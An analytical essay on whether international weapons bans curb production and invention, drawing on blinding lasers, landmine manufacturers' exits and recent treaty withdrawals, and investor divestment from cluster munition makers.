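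Gray still has defenders. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms agreements with Britain or France, while Russia and China have goals that no agreement could reconcile with American ones. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, reviews a century of treaties and argues that America's adversaries ignore limits that become inconvenient.

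Gray was writing about rival powers, whereas the mine and cluster munition treaties grew out of humanitarian campaigns. His argument still applies if military need replaces hostility: governments sign a ban only if they don't need the weapon. But once a treaty has succeeded, a sceptic can always call it unimportant, so testing the claim requires a measure of demand from before the ban.

Gray's defenders also complain that treaties restrain the United States too much. Dodge writes that Washington holds back programmes that would violate even the "spirit" of an agreement, and that it has complied with the nuclear test ban treaty although the Senate rejected it. If so, a ban can stop a law-abiding government from doing something it would otherwise have done.

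### Military value as a predictor

Scharre and Lamberth reach a milder conclusion from a longer list of cases, from ancient bans on poison to the modern ban on cluster munitions. They argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, and that military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet the countries that have them keep them because no other weapon serves the same purpose. Most of the successful bans covered weapons that were not especially effective.

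Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combines her own historical study with a similar one by the legal scholar Sean Watts. She finds that a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, if other means can achieve a similar result, and if armed forces have not yet adopted it. Clear, narrow wording and public revulsion also help.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status seems to have little or no bearing on whether it works. Governments have broken binding treaties and have given up weapons when no treaty required it. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with it.

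Chemical weapons are the main exception. Even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which makes it harder to breathe, see and shoot straight. Most governments have given up that advantage, partly because they fear retaliation in kind. So low military value improves a ban's chances, but a ban can succeed without it.

These studies have two weaknesses as evidence for the sceptics. The researchers already knew which bans had held when they judged how useful each weapon was, and a weapon that nobody has used for decades is easy to describe as ineffective. They also counted a ban as successful if governments showed restraint, which may reveal little about invention.

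### Who joins and who stops

Countries choose whether to join a treaty, and their reasons also affect what they do afterwards. Researchers call this a selection problem. Suppose that 20 countries make a weapon and ten have lost interest in it. When a treaty opens for signature, eight of those ten join.

| | Countries | Still wanted the weapon? | Stopped making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 8 | No | 8 |
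| Stayed out but stopped anyway | 2 | No | 2 |
| Stayed out and continued | 10 | Yes | 0 |

In this example the treaty changed nothing, because every country did what it would have done without it. The treaty still looks very effective, because all eight members stopped, compared with two of the 12 non-members.

Nobody can directly observe how much each government wanted a banned weapon. The best clue comes from countries that stopped ordering the weapon without joining the ban, but their decisions are hard to interpret. The United States stopped ordering new mines without joining the mine treaty. A sceptic would take that as proof that demand can fade without a legal obligation, while a campaigner would say that the treaty had stigmatised mines even for a non-member.

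A ban does not stop countries that stay out of it and continue developing the weapon, but they might have developed more if their export customers had remained. The most useful case would be a government that joined a ban while it still wanted the weapon, and blinding lasers come close to providing one.

### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973 and tried again with Switzerland in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), a Red Cross lawyer, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments in 1986 thought such weapons were science fiction. A few governments were interested in the weapons and opposed a ban, and the rest were largely indifferent.

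Work on laser weapons was nevertheless under way. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) names eight countries with reported research programmes, including the United States, Russia and China. A Chinese state company was advertising a 73-pound device that it said could injure eyes two to three kilometres away. Lasers may already have been used in war. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a 1987 CIA report alleging that Soviet forces had deliberately blinded people with lasers at least twice.

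The American record before the ban strongly supports the sceptics. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million without fully fielding a single system. Human Rights Watch identified ten programmes in May 1995, five of them already dormant. One was Coronet Prince, an Air Force pod meant to disable the optics of air defences, which ran out of money after flight tests in 1989. Haystead (1997) reports in *Optical warfare* that the programme's manager said eye-safety rules had never influenced it.

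The Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 42-pound device mounted on a rifle, was much further along. The Army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 in a $275 million programme, and on 31 August 1995 it awarded a contract for the first 50. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". On 12 October the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). A day later, a conference in Vienna formally adopted the protocol against blinding lasers.

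Officials gave conflicting reasons for the cancellation. In The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, a Pentagon spokesman says the weapon had little real value and its backpack was so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. The same article says the Pentagon bowed to protests. An Army manager later told Haystead that public stigma had killed the programme.

Human Rights Watch, which wanted the ban, agreed that the military value of such lasers was very limited. People who worked on the programmes had told it so, and a gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit anything. But this finding also helped its legal case, in which it weighed military need against suffering. The Marine Corps, however, ranked a laser of this kind 14th among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat.

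Low value alone does not explain the timing of the cancellation, because the backpack was just as heavy in August, when the Army signed the contract, as in October. In between, the Pentagon had changed its policy after a campaign by Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross and a letter from 51 members of Congress. The new policy did not clearly require the cancellation, because it protected only "unenhanced vision" and the Army classed the LCMS as a weapon against optical equipment. Human Rights Watch had thought the wording was designed to save it. The campaign and the coming conference therefore probably ended the programme, and the weapon's modest value made it easy to give up.

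The United States was the only country to oppose a protocol on blinding lasers outright at a preparatory meeting in January 1995, but it accepted one in October after shaping the text. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently, but exempts incidental blinding by other lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. Ten countries also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification. Governments can therefore influence a treaty's wording as well as decide whether to join, and may leave out of the ban whatever they still want. Scharre and Lamberth think the narrow scope helped this ban hold, and that such a clear line would be harder to draw for a general-purpose technology like AI.

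### What happened to the laser work

Some of the LCMS money went to a related but lawful system, the Target Location Observation System (TLOS), which used a weaker laser to find enemy optics. The same contractor, Sanders, was to build 249 of them. The Army restricted Stingray, a larger laser for armoured vehicles, to detection, and by 1997 it had no money for the 48 systems it had once planned. Haystead reports that the ban also slowed or redirected work on anti-sensor lasers, which the protocol allowed, and this is some evidence that the stigma affected lawful work too.

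Other work moved closer to the banned weapon. Human Rights Watch (1998) found that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding programmes since 1995, but also described an "explosion" of work on dazzlers, lasers meant to blind people temporarily. It suspected that the Army was turning TLOS into one, although Army officials had told Haystead that they had no plans to add an attack function. Myron Wolbarsht, an eye specialist at Duke University, told Haystead that a laser strong enough to temporarily blind someone in daylight would almost inevitably do permanent damage.

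China's record is also unclear. Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* quotes the official military newspaper as saying in 2015 that China had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". RSIS (2018), a research school in Singapore, lists two Chinese models called blinding laser weapons alongside several dazzlers. The names alone do not prove that China designed these weapons to blind permanently. Laser research in general has continued, and Donlon (2026), in *New portable laser system from China targets drones*, describes a Chinese laser that a person can carry and use to burn through a drone's wiring or destroy its cameras.

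The protocol therefore did little to slow laser development overall. It may have kept most armies from adopting one use of lasers, but dazzlers already met much of that need.

### Can a ban make weak demand permanent?

Supporters of bans can accept much of this view and still argue that a ban signed while interest is low may matter years later. Military interest in a weapon rises and falls with threats, budgets and technology. If it rises again, a minister who could otherwise simply order the weapon may first have to leave a treaty, change the law and answer to allies and voters.

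For example, suppose a weapon costs a ministry 80 units and is worth 60 in a quiet year and 90 in a tense one. Without a ban, the ministry buys it in the tense year. If breaking a ban does political damage equivalent to 20 units, the ministry buys the weapon only when it is worth more than 100. The ban then prevents the purchase in a tense year, but not after an invasion that raises the weapon's value to 150.

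Some of the original objections to blinding lasers were likely to weaken with time. Human Rights Watch noted that laser diodes had become a third lighter between 1989 and 1993, and the cost of their output had fallen fifteenfold. A later army might have wanted the weapon the Pentagon found too heavy in 1995. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written 20 years after the protocol, states that nobody had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. It suggests that stigma may have restrained even countries outside the protocol. Crootof gives more weight to the availability of dazzlers, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

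A ban can also reduce demand directly. The Marine Corps wanted a laser partly because it feared enemy lasers, so a credible universal ban would have removed part of its reason to buy one. At Red Cross meetings before the ban, experts warned that rich countries would keep their lead in the weapon for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes the warning helped persuade armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had it. Military need in this case depended partly on the outcome of the negotiations, whereas sceptics treat it as fixed before they start.

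### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Records from before a ban would be the best evidence of whether demand was already weak. If budgets and formal requirements had shrunk before anyone expected a treaty, weak demand is the better explanation. If a government cancelled a funded programme that its troops still wanted, as with the LCMS, the ban or the campaign for it was part of the reason. Internal papers would be more reliable than press statements, since a ministry that has given in to protesters may prefer to say the weapon was useless.

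The claim that bans make a loss of interest last needs evidence from periods when a threat has returned. Researchers could compare treaty members and non-members that had all stopped production and then faced similar danger. Sceptics would expect both groups to resume at about the same rate. If the claim is right, members should resume later, buy less or settle for a lawful substitute. The five European departures from the mine treaty support the sceptics' view, but a fair count would also include threatened members that stayed.

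Some governments may also have joined for reasons unrelated to military need, such as an election that brought a more sympathetic party to power. If those countries gave up a weapon their armed forces still wanted, and did not go back to it when similar countries outside the treaty did, weak demand could not explain the difference.

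## Why landmine manufacturers left, and how production is returning

The United States is a good place to look for such records. It never joined the mine treaty, so the treaty could not have forced American manufacturers out, yet all of them had apparently stopped making antipersonnel mines by the end of 1996. Surviving contracts, procurement plans and company letters from those years help show whether the firms left because of the campaign for a ban or because the Pentagon had stopped ordering mines. Several European governments are now finding out whether the loss of capacity lasted.

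### An industry of parts suppliers

The heaviest American investment in new mines came long before the treaty. After a disastrous experience with mines in Vietnam, the Pentagon turned from "dumb" mines, which can stay live for decades, to "smart" ones, which self-destruct after a set time. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) reports that billions of dollars went to corporate laboratories for this work in the 1970s and early 1980s. Between 1985 and 1996, American plants made more than four million new antipersonnel mines, the last of them to replace those used in the 1991 Gulf War.

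No company made a mine from start to finish. The Pentagon usually gave the main contract to one large firm, such as Alliant Techsystems of Minnesota, which bought parts from many others. Some parts were resistors and diodes of the kind found in household appliances. Final assembly often took place in Army-owned factories run by contractors. Human Rights Watch's *Appendix A*, a list of suppliers, includes three firms that also operated government ammunition plants.

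Alliant won about $336 million in mine contracts from 1985 to 1995, including contracts for antitank mines. But Human Rights Watch found no American company that seemed to earn a significant share of its income from mines. A capacitor maker could therefore leave the business while losing little income, and its departure hardly mattered because the main contractor could buy capacitors elsewhere. The government owned many of the assembly lines, so those would remain if a company left.

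### The orders ended first

Manufacturers lost foreign sales first. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a one-year moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines, and later laws extended it. The United States had exported 4.4 million of these mines since 1969, but 2.5 million had gone to Iran, presumably before the 1979 revolution. Exports of the newer scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery can spread over a wide area, were small. Human Rights Watch traced at least $24.7 million of sales to five countries between 1985 and 1992, or about $3 million a year. Alliant's Pentagon contracts were worth roughly $30 million a year.

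The moratorium therefore took away little existing business. It may have taken away more future business, because smart mines could cost 50 times as much as dumb ones and Human Rights Watch thought a lucrative export market was emerging. Demand-pull depends on expected sales, and a firm deciding in 1993 whether to design another smart mine could not count on selling it abroad.

Domestic demand disappeared next. Human Rights Watch cites an October 1994 letter from a Pentagon official to Representative Lane Evans, a sponsor of the moratorium, as evidence that the Pentagon planned to buy no antipersonnel mines through at least the 2004 fiscal year. The letter came three years before the treaty and more than 18 months before the first company's renunciation.

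Work on existing contracts continued for another two years. The last two contracts were for the scatterable mine systems Gator and Volcano. Human Rights Watch believed that no American plant had made an antipersonnel mine since November 1996. Alliant's chief executive, Richard Schwartz, had already told the organisation in August that he expected no further production of self-destructing mines.

The Pentagon also had plenty of mines. In April 1997 it reported a stock of 14 million, of which it planned to destroy three million older ones. The remaining 11 million equalled about 30 years of production at the average rate since 1985. In April 1996, 15 retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded American forces in the Gulf War, had told President Clinton in an open letter that antipersonnel mines were "not essential".

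### What the companies gave up

The campaign reached most of the companies after these decisions. Human Rights Watch identified 47 companies that had made mines, parts or delivery systems, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged. Before publishing their names, it asked each to renounce future work on antipersonnel mines. Seventeen agreed, 17 declined and 13 never replied in writing.

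Motorola was the first company to leave, in the summer of 1996 (Human Rights Watch gives both June and July). A film shot in Cambodia the year before had shown a guerrilla opening a Chinese mine and finding a Motorola chip inside. The company began an internal investigation, and an audit later confirmed that American mines contained its parts too. Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" not to knowingly sell parts intended for antipersonnel mines, and sent its plants a 40-page manual on how to comply. Many of the companies that followed copied the wording of its promise.

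Stigma clearly had some effect here. Motorola had little to gain from the announcement except a better reputation, and smaller firms seemed to see it as a moral leader. But Motorola's promise covered only sales that it knew were for mines, and standard electronic parts often pass through distributors. Vishay, a parts maker that declined to make a similar promise, said it often did not know who the final customer was.

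Several of the 17 had little or no mine business left to give up. Kalmus and Associates, an Illinois supplier, had done no mine work for more than three years and expected no more orders. Hughes Aircraft had built one mine system from 1987 to 1992 and was no longer involved in any. Only a few letters describe a company giving up a product or equipment. ASC Capacitors said it had discontinued the capacitor it used to supply for mines. Plastic Products, a moulding firm, told its customer Accudyne, an Alliant subsidiary, that it would make no more mine parts and would return the tooling. The tooling went back to a company that still refused to rule out future production.

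Dyno Nobel, an explosives company in Utah, first told Human Rights Watch that special circumstances might lead it to supply mine parts again. The Norwegian government owned a majority of its parent company and had banned mine production at home. When Norwegian journalists asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary get round its rules, Dyno Nobel promised within days to stay out of the business. This is the clearest case in the American record of a legal ban changing a company's position, although the ban was Norwegian and there were no orders for it to turn down.

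General Electric, Alliant, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon were among the companies that declined to renounce landmines, though not all the companies that declined wanted to make them. Raytheon had sold the business that once supplied transistors for mines, but did not like to formally renounce any line of work. AAI, a Maryland contractor, said it had no intention of making mines, then asked Human Rights Watch to keep it off the list of companies that had renounced them. It gave no reason, though a firm that depends on the Pentagon might well hesitate to join a public protest against one of the military's weapons. CAPCO, a Colorado supplier, openly said it would go on supporting the country's need for self-destructing mines.

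By 1997, neither the firms that had renounced mines nor those that had refused to were making any. If the pledges had been the main reason for the exit, Alliant and the other holdouts should have kept producing mines for longer. They stopped because their only important customer had stopped buying.

The campaign made little further progress with the companies. In April 2000 Human Rights Watch wrote to 27 of the holdouts, and its *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that only one, Quantic Industries, had changed its position. Three others appeared to have gone out of business, because the letters to them came back undelivered and they were missing from the register that firms must join to bid for defence contracts. The lack of mine orders may have contributed to their closure, but nobody seems to have established the cause.

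### Why the Pentagon stopped buying

Even if the firms left because orders ended, the campaign could still have caused the orders to end. Orders ended partly because warehouses were full and the Gulf War replacement programme was over. But the Pentagon treated antipersonnel mines differently from antitank mines, which a general lack of interest in mines would not explain.

The best example is Volcano, which originally scattered antitank and antipersonnel mines together. By August 1996 the Pentagon had asked Alliant to redesign it to carry only antitank mines, and the Army later bought 13,000 of these for about $46 million. According to Human Rights Watch, the Army made the purchase partly in anticipation of a one-year moratorium on using antipersonnel mines, which was due to begin in February 1999 but never took effect.

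Research followed a similar pattern. In January 1997, 11 months before any government signed the treaty, Assistant Defense Secretary H. Allen Holmes said the Pentagon was doing no research and development on antipersonnel mines and saw no future need for any "in light of the President's direction", meaning Clinton's policy of working towards a worldwide ban. Holmes's statement is unusually direct evidence that a political decision helped to end research on a weapon, although officials have an obvious reason to credit the president.

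Holmes's statement and the redesign of Volcano suggest that politics did more than confirm a loss of interest. The 1994 letter is harder to interpret. It came two years after the export moratorium and in the same year Clinton first called for the "eventual elimination" of antipersonnel mines, so the Pentagon may already have been adjusting to political pressure, or it may simply have decided it had enough mines. The companies' own pledges mattered much less than politics or the loss of interest.

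### American substitutes

Some of the Pentagon's money stayed with mine makers and paid for lawful replacements. Military leaders had resisted an early ban partly because they had no alternative ready, so finding one became a condition of giving the weapon up. The best-known result was Spider, a system of small munitions that a soldier lays by hand and fires by remote control. Alliant developed it with Textron, another weapons manufacturer. An early version also had a setting that let a victim set off the munition, which would have made it an antipersonnel mine under the treaty. Campaigners objected, and the Army eventually gave up that setting.

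Spider is a fairly pure case of substitution. A company that had refused to renounce mines later designed a lawful product for the same customer and much the same purpose. The prospect of a ban had therefore changed the direction of invention, and may even have encouraged it, since the Army might not have paid for a remotely controlled replacement if nobody had objected to the original mines.

Other substitutes already existed. The Claymore is a directional charge that a soldier can fire by remote command or rig with a tripwire. Reference works had classed it as an antipersonnel mine, but as the campaign grew, the Pentagon began calling it a command-detonated munition, and in 1996 Congress removed it from the export moratorium. Its manufacturer, Mohawk Electrical Systems, could keep selling it, and told Human Rights Watch that it would make only Claymores. The Pentagon had nearly a million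 in stock.

### Counting the countries that stopped

American firms were part of a much wider exit. ICBL-CMC's Landmine Monitor 2025 lists 51 confirmed past and present producers of antipersonnel mines. It reports that as many as 40 countries have stopped production and lists 12 as producers.

| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Treaty members that stopped | 36 |
| Non-members that stopped (Egypt, Israel, Nepal, United States) | 4 |
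| Non-members still listed as producers | 12 |
| Sum of these groups | 52 |
| Published total | 51 |

The groups add up to one more than the published total, and ICBL-CMC does not explain the difference. It may not have updated the total after adding a country, or it may doubt one of the exits, as the phrase "as many as 40" might suggest. The count leaves out Taiwan, which banned production in 2006, and five treaty members that deny having produced mines, although some sources describe them as past producers. The categories are so loose that a discrepancy of one country hardly matters.

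The 12 listed countries are Russia, China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Armenia, Cuba, North Korea, South Korea, Vietnam, Myanmar and Singapore. Landmine Monitor's *LM2025 Major Findings* (2025) describes only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as apparently producing or developing mines. The others are listed because they have not promised to stay out of production permanently. Singapore is still listed although its only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business.

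The American entry on ICBL-CMC's list of producers is an extreme case because it has changed only when a president changed the policy. ICBL-CMC removed the United States in 2014, put it back in 2020 and removed it again in 2022, though no American factory made new mines in any of those years. Abramson reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy in December 2025, so the United States could be listed as a producer again even if it makes no mines.

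A more serious problem is that many exits came before the treaty. By April 1997, eight months before the signing ceremony, Human Rights Watch had identified 14 countries that had banned, suspended or halted production, including France, Germany, Italy and Canada. All 14 are among the 36 treaty members that ICBL-CMC now counts as former producers, so more than a third of those exits cannot have resulted from treaty membership. Finland, one of the 14, did not join the treaty until 2012.

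International trade had also largely ended by then. More than 50 countries had said they would not export antipersonnel mines, and Human Rights Watch knew of no major exports in the previous two years. Manufacturers were therefore already leaving when the treaty made their exit permanent on paper. National bans and public pressure had probably caused some of that exit, so its early timing is evidence against the treaty as the cause, but much weaker evidence against the campaign that produced the treaty.

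All five European withdrawals had taken effect by the time the 2026 edition came out on 24 November. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the number of people killed or injured in 2025 (6,929, the most since 2020) partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. That total is a poor guide to new production, since MAG notes that it also includes casualties from other unexploded weapons, some of them decades old. The withdrawals matter more for the number of producers, because two of the five countries, Finland and Poland, are among the 36 former producers and plan to resume production.

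### New designs outside the treaty

The treaty did not stop invention in countries that stayed out. Russia has introduced several mines since 1997. Its POM-3 antipersonnel mine was in development by 2015 and appeared publicly in exercises in 2021. Its designers claimed the sensor could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Markings on POM-3 mines found in Ukraine show Russian factories were making them as recently as 2021. ICBL-CMC also describes a new Russian antivehicle mine and a directional antipersonnel mine that Ukrainian forces said they had captured in 2022.

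In 2004 Russia's defence minister said the country had spent or planned to spend 3.33 billion roubles, then about $116 million, on new engineering munitions, including alternatives to antipersonnel mines. Russia was already making mines before the treaty, so its newer designs are not evidence of displacement.

India announced in 2020 that it would make more of its own antipersonnel mines and stop importing them. Its army reportedly received the first of 700,000 mines of a new type, Nipun, at the end of 2021. Nipun was designed to replace the M-14, an Indian copy of an old American mine, and at least two other new types are reportedly in development. The disappearance of foreign suppliers may have encouraged domestic production, as embargoes did in South Africa. But India had already made mines for years, and it was also trying to reduce its arms imports in general.

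South Korea has a heavily mined border with North Korea and no treaty obligation to stop producing mines, yet its last known production was in 2011, when the company Hanwha made 4,000. The defence ministry reported no production from 2020 to 2023. Even a threatened country outside the treaty can therefore go years without ordering mines, so a similar gap in a treaty member doesn't prove that the treaty worked.

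South Korean production may soon resume. In October 2024 a company called Korea Defense Industry displayed an artillery-delivered mine known as ADAM. Mass production is scheduled for 2030 or 2031, according to government budget documents. Alliant used to make an American mine of the same name, and South Korea bought 877 ADAM shells, worth about $4 million, before the United States stopped exporting them. If the new mine is based on the American one, a former customer will be making the design more than 30 years after the original production line closed. That would be better evidence of displacement than most, although the long delay suggests that South Korea did not urgently need a replacement supplier.

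### Finland, Poland and Lithuania start again

In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming their commitment to the mine treaty. Nine months later it gave notice that it was leaving. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, provided the country is not at war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five had regularly voted for the yearly United Nations resolution supporting the treaty and condemned Russia for using mines in Ukraine.

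Political support for the ban therefore disappeared quickly once governments decided they needed the weapon, but rebuilding production is taking longer. In July 2025 officials told Reuters that Finland and Lithuania could begin making mines in 2026, for themselves and for Ukraine, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. By October 2026 Finland had not signed a contract and was aiming for production by 2028.

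Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, or €100 each. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the plan as a danger to civilians. Some popular types of mine cost as little as $3 in the 1990s, but the comparison is rough because prices have risen and Finland may want a more complicated mine. €100 million is a modest sum for a defence ministry. About six Finnish firms are thought capable of making the mines, so the country still has potential suppliers despite the long absence of orders.

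Poland can resume production even more easily. Its state-owned manufacturer, Belma, already makes antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so it has kept a factory and workers with closely related skills. Exempting these mines made the treaty easier for governments to accept in 1997, but it has also made the treaty easier to reverse. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of antipersonnel mines.

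ICBL-CMC does not list Lithuania among past producers, which suggests that a country can plan to start making mines without having made them before. A simple mine requires far less specialised knowledge than a jet engine or a nerve agent. If the treaty caused any lasting loss of capacity in Europe, the main effect so far seems to be a delay of two or three years, part of which would be due to ordinary procurement.

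A country can also restart production without restarting invention, because its army can order an old or foreign design and get a useful mine without new research. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have so far announced quantities and intentions, which are little evidence of how much design work was lost while they were members. A long search for engineers or repeated failures in testing would suggest that the loss was serious.

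### Volunteer workshops in Ukraine

Ukraine remains bound by the treaty. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, but the other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw during a war. Ukraine's official position, stated in its April 2025 report to the treaty members, is that it makes no antipersonnel mines.

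ICBL-CMC found many indications on Ukrainian social media that companies and individuals were making antipersonnel mines for drones to drop. One organisation that says it takes requests directly from the military has apparently mass-produced them since at least January 2025. Another appealed to the public for money to make 10,000, and said its workshop had started before the United States agreed to send mines. The evidence comes mainly from the groups themselves, which had reason to exaggerate because they were raising funds, and nobody has established how many mines they made.

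If the posts are accurate, volunteers and small workshops are making mines in a country whose government had promised not to produce them, which is what displacement would look like. Ukraine meets most of the conditions for it. Its soldiers badly want mines, small workshops can make crude ones, and a government at war has little reason to raid those workshops. The ban may have influenced who made the mines, since production in a state factory would have been an open violation. It is less clear that the ban increased total production, because Ukrainian volunteers also make many lawful weapons for the army.

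The workshops also show one way informal production can be worse. The second group boasted that its mines had no self-destruct mechanism, whereas American mines of the 1980s usually did. A state factory might have made mines that stopped being dangerous after the battle, but it might equally have made older types that stayed dangerous, as many did before 1997.

### How to separate the ban from the lost orders

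A new American order would be the best test of whether the stigma has lasted. Nineteen companies renounced antipersonnel mines in 1996 and 1997, Quantic followed by 2000, and 23 known holdouts were apparently still in business that year. If the Pentagon now asked for bids, researchers could see whether the companies that had renounced mines declined to bid more often than the holdouts, and whether the Pentagon had to pay more as a result. Many of these firms have since merged or changed owners, and the holdouts probably always depended more on military work, so a raw comparison would exaggerate the effect of the pledges. But if both groups bid at the same rate, it would be hard to argue that the stigma had lasted.

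Pentagon procurement papers from before October 1992, when the export moratorium began, would be the most useful records for explaining why manufacturers first left. If planners had already decided to buy no more antipersonnel mines after replacing those used in the Gulf War, demand weakened before the moratorium. If they had expected another generation of smart mines and dropped it only after Congress and the president intervened, politics was a larger cause. Budgets for antitank mines over the same period would show how much of the decline reflected the end of the Cold War.

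Finland and Norway are the obvious comparison in Europe. Both border Russia, both once made antipersonnel mines, and both had stopped by 1997. Norway has stayed in the treaty and in 2025 joined the countries expressing concern about the withdrawals. The ban may still be restraining a government that would otherwise buy mines, but Norway's border with Russia is also much shorter than Finland's, and its army may have less use for them. Norwegian military advice from before the government decided to stay would help show which explanation is right.

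## Whether investors' withdrawal ended cluster munition production

American landmine makers stopped production when the Pentagon stopped ordering, and investors played little part. Campaigners against cluster munitions put far more pressure on banks and pension funds than campaigners against landmines had, and several manufacturers later left the business. But some of those companies were losing customers at the same time, so their exits alone do not prove that divestment worked. Companies that still had willing customers when investors objected provide the best evidence of whether it did.

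### From a ban on assistance to exclusion lists

The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not mention investment, but it forbids members to assist anyone in doing what it bans. Campaigners argue that financing a manufacturer counts as assistance. Dozens of governments accept this reading, though far fewer had made it law by 2017. One objection is that someone who buys shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. Another is that a large company may spend a loan on an unrelated product.

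New Zealand's Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act 2009 makes it an offence to invest money knowing that it will pay for developing or producing cluster munitions. Such knowledge would be hard to prove against a pension fund with shares in a conglomerate. PAX, which published lists of manufacturers and their investors, applied a wider test. It counted a company as a producer if any part of its turnover, "however small", came from cluster munitions or their key components, according to its *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions*.

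Norway's state fund, which invests the country's oil money in more than 7,000 companies, has one of the most influential exclusion lists. Its Council on Ethics looked for companies that made forbidden weapons and recommended excluding them. *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* notes that these exclusions followed almost automatically from the rules, while cases about a company's conduct needed more judgement.

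The fund's exclusion list is older than the treaty. The fund excluded the American company Raytheon in 2005 for making cluster munitions and revoked the exclusion in January 2017, according to Norges Bank's *Decision to revoke exclusion of company from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017). The Council on Ethics' case list, *Cluster munitions*, records that the council recommended excluding the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha in 2007 and Textron in 2008. Hanwha stayed in the business for another 13 years and Textron for nine. Exclusion by one very large fund did not force a quick exit, though it may have added to pressure that built up slowly.

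The council lost its power to recommend exclusions in November 2025, when the finance ministry began a review. It now sends its assessments privately to the central bank, Norges Bank, instead of publishing recommendations. In October 2026 a government commission proposed that the bank normally exclude a company only after trying and failing to influence it. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that the commission also wants to readmit some nuclear weapons makers based in countries allied with Norway.

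Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a "paradox" that the fund cannot invest in companies on which NATO's deterrent depends. Several parties that support his government objected strongly, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). The proposed exception does not cover cluster munitions, but the argument for it suggests that investors' rules, like treaty membership, depend partly on whether a country thinks it needs the weapon.

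### What refusing a share costs the company

The standard economic argument for divestment is that it makes capital more expensive for the company. If some investors refuse its shares, the others must hold all of them. Each willing investor then has more money at stake in the company and demands a higher return for the extra risk. This effect is limited to risks specific to the company, because the refusing investors still share the general risks of the economy through their other holdings.

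In a simple version of the model, where all investors are equally cautious, the yearly premium for this company risk is

premium = γwσ² / (1 − q)

Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, w is the company's share of the whole market, σ² is the variance of the part of the company's return that other stocks cannot reproduce, and q is the fraction of investors, by wealth, who refuse the stock. If 20% refuse, the rest must each hold 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much as before, so the premium rises by the same factor.

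This penalty is small because the premium is tiny to begin with. In an invented example, a company is worth $10 billion in a $20 trillion market, γ is 3, and the company's own risk makes its return vary by 25% a year. The premium then starts at about 0.009% a year.

| Investors refusing | Premium multiplied by | Extra return owed to shareholders each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | $0.23 million |
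| 50% | 2 | $0.94 million |
| 90% | 10 | $8.4 million |

The first two amounts would be negligible for a $10 billion company. However, the penalty applies to the whole company, even if cluster munitions are a tiny part of its sales. A conglomerate that earns $200,000 a year from these weapons would be slightly better off without them once 20% of investors refuse its shares. It could close the unit or sell it to an owner who does not need those investors. Under the model, diversified companies therefore have a reason to leave the business, but the model does not predict that the weapon will disappear.

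Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, developed this argument for polluting companies, which could pay to clean up to win back investors who had refused to hold their shares. With realistic figures, no polluter would find this worthwhile unless more than 20% of investors refused, and at the time at most about 10% did. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) are more sceptical. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, they estimate that existing divestment changes a company's cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to affect what it builds. They advise investors with ethical aims to keep their shares and vote.

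Studies of actual returns disagree. If many investors shun a share, its price should be lower and its later returns higher. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares earned roughly 3% a year more than comparable ones, far more than the simple model would suggest. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) included weapons makers and attributed the extra return to ordinary features of the companies, such as high profitability. *On the Price of Morals in Markets* (Hoepner and Schopohl, 2018) examined companies that the Norwegian fund and Sweden's state pension funds had excluded, and found no abnormal return. None of these studies isolates cluster munitions, and there are probably too few manufacturers for a reliable estimate.

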